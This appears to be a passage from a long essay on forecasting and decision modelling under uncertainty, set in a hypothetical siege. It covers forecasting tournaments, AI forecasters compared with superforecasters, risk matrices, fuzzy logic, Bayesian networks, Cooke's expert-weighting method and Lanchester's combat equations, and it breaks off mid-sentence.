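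A later tournament produced more encouraging results. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a contest on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited volunteers, randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups, and gave a random subset an hour's training in topics such as base rates and cognitive biases. For its official forecasts, the team averaged forecasters' answers, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 per cent. It named the top 2 per cent of each year's forecasters *superforecasters*, and they generally stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. The Hindustan Times'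 *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research finding that superforecasters' predictions 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary participants' predictions did 60 days ahead.

Friedman and colleagues used the project's records to test whether exact numbers are worth having. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, and rounded each one to the middle of the band that a verbal scale would have put it in. A scale with two bands corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", which indicate only that something is more likely than not. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. They then measured how much worse the Brier scores became on an average question:

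| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203's seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding to three bands made superforecasters' scores 54.7 per cent worse on the median question, but such percentages look dramatic partly because the original errors are so small. If a superforecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that does not happen, her squared error is 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 16.7 per cent, the middle of the lowest band, raises the error to 0.028, which is nearly 280 times as large but still small. Even so, coarse scales clearly discard information, most of it from the best forecasters.

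Directive 203's scale does rather well in the test. For forecasters as a whole, it loses 0.7 per cent of a score of 0.153, or about 0.001. However, the calculation assumes that every reader knows the bands and takes the middle value. Nobody in the study forecast in words or read another person's words, so the calculation leaves out the kind of misunderstanding that worried Kent. The case for numbers is therefore probably stronger than this column of the table suggests.

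The participants were volunteers, and they forecast only 76 days ahead on average. Professional analysts sometimes do well too. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes that found the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated.

### Uncertainty, ranges and false precision

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between *risk*, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from many similar cases, and *uncertainty*, where they can't. Dice and fire insurance involve risk. On this view, a war with no close precedent involves uncertainty, and any probability assigned to it is a guess presented as a calculation. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability".

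Friedman and colleagues accept that subjective estimates may not be scientific in Keynes's sense, but they treat the value of the numbers as something to test. Rounding away forecasters' finer distinctions made the forecasts less accurate, which would not have happened if those distinctions had been arbitrary. Nobody had chosen the questions for their suitability to statistical methods. This is a good answer for events a few months away, but Keynes was also thinking of prices and interest rates twenty years ahead, which the tournament did not test. Kent liked odds, but he would have agreed with Knight about some requests. When officials insisted on figures for weapons that another country might not yet have decided to build, his office labelled the results "assumptions" and in one case printed a warning across the tables in red.

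Other critics accept numbers but argue for *imprecise probabilities*: when evidence is thin, a forecaster should give a range, such as 50 to 80 per cent, rather than a single number. Friedman and colleagues reply that if the true probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, the range has the same expected value as its midpoint. A defender of ranges would answer that the forecaster doesn't know whether every value is equally likely. The dispute matters less for a commander who has to decide tonight, because he must treat the probability as either above or below the threshold at which he would act. The width of the range matters more if he can wait. A patrol might move an estimate of 50 per cent for a poorly observed garrison to 20 or 90 by morning, while no patrol will change the odds on a coin toss. So the officer should report both her best single number and how far new evidence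 could shift it.

The most common objection to numerical probabilities inside intelligence agencies is false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that exact figures would imply more rigour than it intended. In a reply to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Mellers accepted that the concern can be real, but said that with coarse scales "it is the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters whose beliefs are being discarded".

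The data support her on most of the scale and Lowenthal on part of it. Between 57 and 71 per cent, replacing forecasts with a single middle value made scores 2.3 per cent worse on average, so the difference between 6 and 7 in 10 carried some information. Results were mixed for forecasts below 15 or above 85 per cent. Rounding them made the average score worse but slightly improved the score on the median question. Under another scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both. Rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts less accurate in every version. Many ordinary forecasters who said 2 per cent seem to have been overconfident and would have done better to say 7. A staff can find out which of its analysts have this habit only if they write down numbers.

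### AI forecasters against the best humans

For most of this history the forecasters were people. Software built on language models has now nearly caught up with the best of them on public questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its top human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best AI systems, or bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros were ahead:

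| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the last of these, so luck could easily explain the gap. This does not prove that the teams are equal, because the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. That is small enough to rule out a gap like those of early 2025, but not a modest lead for either side. Individual Pros took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

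Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. In the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares these placings to exhibition results because tournaments are a less stringent test than head-to-head contests.

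A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, gives similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The human baseline is weak because the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares continuously improving software with human forecasts from a fixed point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

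Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and the entrants receive the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August, in *The Copier Line*, that none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast had not beaten it either. On those questions, two entrants may look equally good partly because both stay close to the market's price.

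Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied mostly on *backtesting*, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May, argues for distrusting these claims because the answers can reach a model through its training or searches. Such leakage can't explain the results of live tournaments, where the events haven't happened yet.

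These results weaken the idea that forecasting one-off events depends on a feel for human affairs that machines lack. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than its author once thought, and that people often use it because the full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. But much of what the officer outside the besieged town knows is secret or exists only in her interpreter's memory, and no public tournament tests forecasts made from that kind of evidence.

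### What scores leave open

A score measures how well someone answered a question, but somebody else has to decide which questions are worth asking. IARPA needed questions precise enough for a judge to record the outcome. A judge can record whether a garrison left before Friday, but "Is the garrison losing heart?" is too vague, even though it may be closer to what the commander wants to know. Misjudgements of morale lay behind the poor estimates of Afghan and Ukrainian resistance. A staff can replace the vague question with several precise ones about desertions or surrenders, but these are proxies, and choosing them takes judgement. Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. But an analyst can improve her average score by sticking to easy questions, so scores are a fair comparison only between people who have answered the same questions.

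Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as whether the garrison will leave *if* the brigade attacks. Nobody can score that forecast if the brigade waits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there expect gradual improvement. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. It is unknown how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to wars.

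Some events are too rare or too distant for forecasters to build up a track record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about nuclear war, pandemics and other long-term dangers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. This result gives little help in choosing between the groups' forecasts for the rest of the century.

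Waiting would not help much either. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 2 per cent. Fifty years without a nuclear war would have about a 61 per cent chance of happening if the first analyst is right, and about 36 per cent if the second is. Those fifty years would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one, although the higher estimate implies twice the danger each year. A government that has to plan for such a war can't wait for the forecasts to be scored, so it will have to examine each analyst's reasons.

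## Methods for encoding qualitative judgements in formal models

The officer's probability covers only whether the garrison is bluffing. To choose a plan, the staff also has to weigh surprise, supply and the civilians in the town. Several formal methods can combine all of these into advice. They require different inputs from the experts, and all rest on assumptions that a busy staff can easily overlook.

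### Adding up ratings

The simplest method is weighted scoring. Staff rate each plan low, medium or high on each criterion, convert the ratings to numbers, multiply each number by a weight for the criterion's importance, and add up the results. This assumes that the gaps between the numbers match the real differences between the ratings, and that strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another at a fixed rate.

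Suppose plan A is high on surprise and low on supply, while plan B is medium on both, and the two criteria matter equally. The better plan then depends on which numbers the staff picks for the ratings:

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | A |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | B |

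All three sets of numbers preserve the order of the ratings, which is all that an ordinal scale provides. If "low" is 0, "high" is 1 and "medium" is some point *m* in between, plan A scores 1 and plan B scores 2*m*. Plan A therefore wins if "medium" is closer to "low", and plan B wins if it is closer to "high". A staff may well be able to judge which it is closer to without knowing the exact size of either step. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the usual division between ordinal scales and scales with equal steps is too coarse, and this kind of partial knowledge seems a good example of what that division leaves out.

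This is consistent with Dawes's finding that crude sums of cues predict well over many cases, where a slightly wrong coding rarely changes much. But a commander chooses once, often between closely matched plans, so a small coding error can change which plan ranks first.

The user of a *risk matrix* rates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and a table converts the two ratings into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) notes that people apply them to subjects including terrorism, and that several documents, including an American military standard, encouraged their spread. He adds that little research has rigorously checked whether they improve decisions.

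A risk matrix can rank two threats in the wrong order whatever cut-offs its designer chooses. Suppose "medium" likelihood starts at one third, and "medium" damage means losing 10 to 20 trucks. An ambush with a 35 per cent chance of destroying 11 trucks is medium on both. A minefield with a 30 per cent chance of destroying 19 trucks is low on likelihood and medium on damage. Any sensible matrix ranks the ambush higher, but the expected loss is 3.9 trucks for the ambush and 5.7 for the minefield. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying mainly on such rankings because of these reversals, and because ratings can hide that one risk is many times larger than the rest.

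*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal ratings with probabilities and measured quantities. That is good advice when the staff has the figures, as it does for trucks. For something like surprise, the staff may have only ratings, but it can at least check whether the same plan ranks first under every reasonable way of assigning numbers to them.

Some new models still do arithmetic on ratings. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), on the risk of cyber attacks, asks experts how effective a security measure is and multiplies each answer by the expert's rating of her own expertise. An expert who rates herself 4 therefore counts twice as much as one who rates herself 2, although nobody has shown that she knows twice as much. The damage is limited because the model also calculates an unweighted version and uses the most cautious result.

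### If-then rules

A *rule-based expert system* applies an expert's rules to the facts of a case. It finds rules whose conditions match the facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. One rule might be that a garrison with less than a week's ammunition and no relief force nearby is vulnerable to encirclement. Another might be to recommend encirclement if the garrison is vulnerable to it and the attackers can wait. If the garrison in the town has five days of ammunition, no relief force is nearby, and the attackers can wait, the system would recommend encirclement, and it could print the two rules as its explanation.

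The best-known early system was MYCIN, a set of roughly 500 rules that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. In 1979 Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, some from MYCIN and some from Stanford's own doctors. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's plans acceptable, and no more than 62.5 per cent of any faculty member's. So rules can capture a good deal of expertise, at least in a narrow field with written case records.

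Getting the rules out of the experts took much longer than programming the software that applied them. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this the bottleneck. An engineer had to interview the expert, turn the answers into rules, run them on test cases, and take the mistakes back to the expert. Experts, like the neonatal nurses, often could not explain what they did, and the rules they could state usually had exceptions. The rules also interfered with one another. A system with 500 rules has 124,750 pairs that might conflict, and adding one more rule creates another 500. When the subject changed, someone had to find every affected rule.

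A military staff writing rules about sieges would face all these difficulties and would have few cases to test the rules on. Rules work better for matters the organisation has decided itself, such as who must approve an air strike, because the expertise in those matters consists of the written rules.

### Degrees of membership

Rules need thresholds, and thresholds create odd results for cases near them. If "high civilian presence" begins at 4,000 people, a town of 4,000 triggers a rule that a town of 3,999 does not. In 1965 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed *fuzzy sets*, in which something can have any degree of membership between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy logic* is a way of calculating with those degrees.

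A staff might decide that a town with 1,000 civilians or fewer does not belong to the set "high civilian presence" at all, that one with 5,000 or more belongs to it fully, and that the degree rises steadily in between. For a town with *x* civilians in that range, the degree of membership is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{x - 1000}{4000}$$

The besieged town, with 4,000 civilians, belongs to the set "high civilian presence" to degree 0.75. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If the town's streets count as narrow to degree 0.6, the rule "if civilian presence is high and the streets are narrow, avoid artillery" applies with strength 0.6. The software then combines the conclusions of all the rules, giving more influence to the rules that apply more strongly.

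The 0.75 measures vagueness, not a 75 per cent chance. If the staff counted the civilians and found exactly 4,000, the degree would still be 0.75, because it is unclear how far the word "high" reaches. Suppose another town has a 75 per cent chance of holding 6,000 civilians and a 25 per cent chance of being empty. Its civilian presence is either fully high or not high at all, and the staff doesn't know which. A drone flight could settle that, but it couldn't settle how well "high" describes 4,000 civilians. A tool that recorded both towns as 0.75 would therefore not show the staff where a drone flight could help.

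Probabilities and fuzzy degrees of truth also combine differently. The probability that a town is both empty and not empty is zero, but fuzzy logic gives the statement "civilian presence is high and not high" a degree of 0.25 in the besieged town. That is an acceptable description of a borderline case, though it would make no sense as a probability.

In fuzzy logic, somebody has to choose where the line that assigns degrees starts and ends, and taking the smaller of two degrees treats narrow streets and civilian numbers as if they shared a scale. These problems are manageable in machine control because engineers can correct the results. The Japanese city of Sendai began running underground trains with a fuzzy controller in 1987, and engineers can adjust a controller like that until the trains stop smoothly. A brigade does not get such regular feedback, and a degree of civilian presence does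 not determine whether an attack is proportionate.

### Probabilities joined in a network

For questions about what is true or what will happen, a *Bayesian network* combines judgements in the form of probabilities. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. The diagram has a node for each uncertain factor and an arrow from each factor to those it directly influences. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. When evidence comes in about one node, the software updates the others with Bayes' theorem, which *A Bayesian Network Approach for Enhancing Security-Focused Decision Support Systems* (2026) states for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*:

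$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The smallest useful network has two nodes. Suppose the officer starts with even odds that the garrison will hold. She judges that reports of desertion are 20 per cent likely to reach her if it will hold and 60 per cent likely if it won't. Then reports arrive, and the chance of its holding falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

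If she had said 40 per cent instead of 60, the answer would have been 33 per cent. Only the ratio between her two figures matters. If she had said 10 and 30 per cent, the answer would still have been 25 per cent, so she can concentrate on how likely the reports are from a garrison that is about to give up, relative to one that is not.

The arrows in the diagram matter as much as the numbers. Suppose a second report of desertion arrives. If the two reports are independent once we know whether the garrison will hold, the chance of its holding falls from 25 to 10 per cent. If both reports come from the same deserter, who talked to two patrols, the chance stays at 25 per cent. The diagram would then need another node for the shared source, with arrows to both reports. A missing arrow means that two things have no direct influence on each other, but arrows are easy to forget because leaving one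 out doesn't look like making a claim. *A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) recommends that builders justify missing arrows in detail.

Larger networks need many more numbers. If whether the garrison holds depends on five yes-or-no factors, the officer has to supply 32 probabilities, one for each combination. With three levels for each factor, she has to supply 243, many of them for combinations she has never seen or imagined. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) compares two shortcuts in a software company. In the *weighted sum algorithm*, experts fill in a few rows of the table and the algorithm interpolates the rest. In the *ranked nodes method*, they give each cause a weight and the method calculates the whole table. The ranked nodes method normally places low, medium and high at equal intervals,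 which reintroduces the assumption that caused trouble in weighted scoring. Other researchers now have language models fill in the tables, as in *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), where a health care example with only eight variables needed 99 numbers.

Armed forces have been interested in such networks for some time. *The Centre of Gravity Network Effects Tool*, by Falzon and Priest, describes COGNET, an Australian defence tool that represents what an enemy's main source of strength depends on, so that planners can work out which weaknesses to attack.

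*Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (Drury and Smith, 2024) describes how academics and British police build libraries of these networks for different kinds of criminal plot, including terrorist attacks with vehicles. The police cannot show the academics their secret data, so the academics build a version from public sources and the police fill in a parallel version behind a firewall. Much of the evidence about a plot appears only after the attack or the arrests, for instance in court hearings, and only the suspect fully knows what he intends. Judgement has to fill these gaps, and the police can revise the resulting probabilities as evidence arrives.

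In this project, the team first asks the police which factors best describe how such a crime unfolds, then how the factors influence one another, and only then for probabilities. Finally, it adds the probabilities specific to the suspect. Drury and Smith think that the diagram, which experts can justify in ordinary language, tends to last longer than the numbers. This is plausible, since a van attack requires a van however likely the suspect is to get one.

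To recommend an action, the software also needs a *utility*, a number for how good or bad each outcome would be. For every option *d*, including doing nothing, it multiplies the utility *U* of each possible outcome *a* by the probability of that outcome under the option, and adds up the results:

$$\bar{U}(d) = \sum_a U(a)\,p_d(a)$$

The model recommends the option with the highest total. Drury and Smith's outcomes include harm to the public and the police resources an intervention would use, so somebody has to decide how much each counts relative to the other.

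### Keeping only the signs

An expert who can't give a probability can often say whether one factor makes another more or less likely. *Qualitative probabilistic networks*, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman introduced in 1990, keep the diagram of a Bayesian network but replace its probability tables with signs. In a model of whether a garrison will hold out, for example, a plus sign on the arrow from supplies to holding out means that better supplies never make the garrison less likely to hold, whatever the other factors are. A minus sign means the opposite, and a question mark means that the direction of the effect is unknown or varies.

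Signs along a chain multiply as in school arithmetic. Shelling reduces supplies and supplies help the garrison to hold, so by that route shelling makes holding less likely. If two routes lead to the same result, their signs add. Two minuses make a minus, but a plus and a minus leave the answer open:

$$(+) \otimes (-) = (-) \qquad\qquad (+) \oplus (-) = \;?$$

Suppose shelling also angers the defenders, and angry defenders fight harder. One route now has a minus sign and the other a plus, so the staff cannot use the network to decide whether to shell the town. Wellman, in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, accepts that conclusions from signs are much weaker than those from full probabilities, but finds them valuable for rejecting plainly inferior plans and showing where the real trade-offs lie. For example, the staff can immediately reject a plan that helps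 the garrison by every route and gains nothing else. Most plans that reach a commander have already passed that kind of test, and they differ in trade-offs that signs cannot resolve. Later methods use numbers only for the ambiguous part of the network, so the expert has fewer questions to answer than if every part needed numbers.

Even signs can mislead. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, shows that many published inferences are mathematically wrong when factors have more than two levels, because they rely on a symmetry that doesn't hold. People tend to assume that if training makes strong resistance more likely, stronger resistance must make it more likely that the garrison is trained. Suppose that half of all garrisons are trained, and that they resist as follows:

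| Garrison | Weak resistance | Moderate | Fierce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Untrained | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Training shifts resistance upwards throughout, but a plus sign in both directions would have been wrong. A garrison that resists moderately has an 82 per cent chance of being trained, while one that resists fiercely has only a 53 per cent chance, because many untrained garrisons fight fiercely if they fight at all.

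### Asking a panel of experts

All these methods depend on experts' judgements, and *structured elicitation* collects them without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, used one version, the IDEA protocol, to obtain its numbers. Eighteen experts first answered the questions separately. At a two-day workshop in 2019 they split into two groups, each with a facilitator who showed them the anonymised answers and led a discussion of each question. Under the protocol, experts then revise their answers privately, and the organisers combine them mathematically. Anonymity would matter at least as much in a military headquarters, where a captain may hesitate to contradict a colonel.

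The organisers still have to decide whose answers should count for more. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which weights experts by how well they answer *seed questions*. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. For the oyster study, two specialists helped write fifteen seed questions and so could not join the panel.

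For each question, an expert usually gives three figures: one that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle estimate, and one with a 95 per cent chance of being too high. If the question is how many shells the garrison fired last week, she might say 200, 500 and 1,200. Over 20 such questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should find about one true answer below her lowest figure, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above it. Cooke's method measures how far the real shares *s* depart from the expected shares *p* over *N* questions:

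$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

It then calculates *C*, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have had a result at least this bad by luck. A separate score, *I*, rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to

$$C \times I$$

as long as *C* is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. In the standard version, the software chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

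The method penalises poor calibration severely. If the true answers to four of 20 questions fall outside an officer's ranges, two on each side, and the others divide evenly, her *C* is about 0.62. If ten fall outside a second officer's ranges, five on each side, her *C* is about 0.00014, and she would need ranges more than 4,000 times as informative as the first officer's to get the same weight. Experts quite often score that low. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that three quarters had a *C* below 0.05.

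### Does weighting by performance work?

An early comparison found that Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cautions that this comparison used the same seed questions to set and test the weights, and that it measured success with Cooke's own score.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the first problem in 33 later studies. They set the weights on 80 per cent of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Its calibration score was only 75 per cent of that for equal weighting, but its answers were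 about twice as informative. Cooke's score multiplies the two figures, so its overall score was about 1.5 times as high. For some decisions, such as a commander's choice of how much ammunition to carry, a narrow range that misses the truth more often may still be the worse guide.

Earlier tests by other researchers had given less encouraging results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which luck could explain. Cooke objects that this test is biased, and his example is convincing. One expert says a coin has an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another says 20 per cent. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, so they deserve equal weight. But if one tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tails only a 32 per cent chance.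 Removing a heads has the opposite effect, so the panel is penalised whichever toss is removed.

Results from outside Cooke's collection of studies are mixed. When the World Health Organization asked experts how people catch food-borne diseases, equal weights tended to produce better-calibrated estimates and performance weights more informative ones, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), performance weights made people's combined forecasts of Covid deaths worse under one way of filling in missing forecasts and better under another. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), on inflation forecasts, calls equal weighting difficult to beat in practice.

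Part of the problem is the small number of seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's view that ten are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. This criticism seems too strict as an objection to the whole method, which only has to tell good experts from very bad ones, but it is fair when applied to fine distinctions between two decent experts.

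The questions may also be less independent than they look. Calleo examined a panel on political violence that answered 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different parts of the world. An expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge would have been wrong on many of these because of a single misjudgement. By Calleo's main estimate, the 21 questions carried as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had a *C* below 0.001, and the standard method gave 98.2 per cent of the weight to one of them. Correcting for the dependence still left the panel with poor scores, but it moved about an eighth of the weight to two other experts.

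Giving one expert nearly all the weight is risky, and Calleo's simulations suggest that it wastes most of the benefit of having a panel. On new questions, the standard version reduced errors by at most 6 per cent compared with equal weights, and in one case slightly increased them. Removing the cut-off, so that every expert kept some weight, reduced errors by 13 to 19 per cent. Real experts may differ from simulated ones, but the Good Judgment Project's weighted averages also drew on many forecasters.

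Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting their answers by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a plain average of experts' middle estimates as its baseline. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights and taking the middle of the result improved on that baseline by 46 per cent, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Plain averages do badly because a few estimates are wildly wrong. If nine officers think a garrison has about 500 shells and a tenth says 50,000, the average is 5,450.

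Most of this evidence concerns measurable quantities such as shells or infections. A commander who wants to know whether a garrison will hold is asking for the probability of an event, and *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* notes that the case for Cooke's weights does not rest on such probabilities. A staff could reasonably start with equal weights, still ask the seed questions, and drop anyone whose ranges hardly ever contain the true value.

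### Variables, structure and weights

The largest choices in building a model are about which variables to include, and people make them before eliciting any numbers. A network can't respond to the garrison's quarrel over pay unless somebody adds a node for it, however carefully the staff elicits the numbers. According to Drury and Smith, much of the police's expertise goes into choosing the variables, a step that analysts with plentiful data often skip because they use whichever ones are in their data. Weighted scoring and rules also depend on who chose the factors.

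Data can sometimes correct a model's structure. If past desertion reports come in clusters, the builders can add the missing arrow. But with only a dozen sieges on record, they will mostly have to rely on argument. One officer may think hunger wears down a garrison's will to fight, while another thinks it makes surrender look more dangerous, and they would draw different diagrams.

A "weight" can express a factual estimate, such as how strongly desertion signals collapse, or a value judgement, such as how much a day's delay matters compared with ten casualties. A staff should keep the two separate. Seed questions cannot test value judgements, so scoring well on them does not qualify an expert to settle those judgements. A weighted score combines both kinds of weight, so a commander who accepts the total accepts someone's values as well as their estimates.

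The commander can at least find out which choices in the model affect his decision by having the staff change them one at a time. Suppose he will attack only if the chance that the garrison holds is below 30 per cent. The officer estimates that a garrison about to give up would produce desertion reports 60 per cent of the time. With that estimate, the chance that the garrison holds is 25 per cent, and the commander attacks. If the estimate is 40 per cent, the chance rises to 33 per cent, and he waits. Since this estimate can change the decision, the staff should spend the evening questioning deserters. They should also ask someone who did not help build the model to look for what it leaves out, because changing the numbers won't reveal missing factors.

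## Morale and the will to fight

The brigade's choice depends mostly on whether the garrison will hold, and that depends largely on its *will to fight*, the disposition of soldiers, units or governments to start and keep fighting. Connable (2022), in *Structuring Cultural Analyses*, calls will to fight the most important factor in war. The American armed forces officially agree, yet Marine Corps doctrine also quotes the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who called the human will the "chief incalculable" of war. These views are hard to reconcile, because showing that a factor matters most requires some way of telling how much of it each side had.

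### When the larger army breaks first

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out what should happen when two forces shoot at each other and every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers still fighting on the two sides, and let *α* and *β* be the rates at which one soldier of each side hits the enemy:

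$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B \qquad\qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A$$

It follows that *αA*² − *βB*² stays the same throughout the battle, which is Lanchester's *square law*. Numbers count twice because a bigger force fires more shots and also takes more hits to destroy. An army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to fight it to a draw.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers meet 800 with equal weapons, and both sides fight to the last man. The difference between the squares of their numbers is 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000, so when the smaller side has nobody left, the larger still has √360,000 = 600 soldiers.

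Real armies nearly always stop long before that. Suppose the larger side breaks and runs once it has lost 10 per cent of its soldiers, and the smaller side once it has lost 30 per cent. When the larger side is down to 900, the smaller has √(810,000 − 360,000), or about 671. It has lost only 16 per cent, so it holds, and the larger side runs. Other breaking points give other results:

| Larger side breaks at | Smaller side breaks at | Who breaks first | Opponents still standing |
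|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Smaller side destroyed | 600 |
| 10% losses | 30% losses | Larger side | 671 |
| 20% losses | 30% losses | Smaller side | 821 |
| 30% losses | 10% losses | Smaller side | 937 |

To make up for breaking at 10 per cent losses, the larger side would need soldiers about 72 per cent more effective, or about 1,311 soldiers instead of 1,000. So in this model a difference in morale can outweigh a large difference in weapons or numbers. But the larger side wins once its breaking point passes 18 per cent, so a staff that could only place that point between 10 and 25 per cent could not predict the winner.

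A unit may not even have a fixed breaking point. In 1954 Dorothy Clark of the US Army's Operations Research Office examined infantry battalions from the Second World War and found that they gave way at widely varying levels of loss. She concluded that the combat record did not support any single percentage at which a battalion stops being effective. The square law also leaves out terrain, reinforcements and soldiers who can't see the enemy, but it shows how much an answer can depend on a number that nobody has measured.

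### Dupuy's missing factor

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, tried to work backwards to the human factor from real battles. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, describes how he compared what each side brought to a battle with what it achieved. He calculated each side's combat power from scores for its weapons, a method for adding them up across a force, and adjustments for the situation. He scored results by how far a side accomplished its mission, the casualties it inflicted and suffered, and the ground it gained or held. Where results and combat power did not match, he attributed the remaining gap largely to the quality of the troops, including their leadership, training and morale. He called it the *combat effectiveness value*. With *R* for results and *P* for combat power, the value for side 1 against side 2 is

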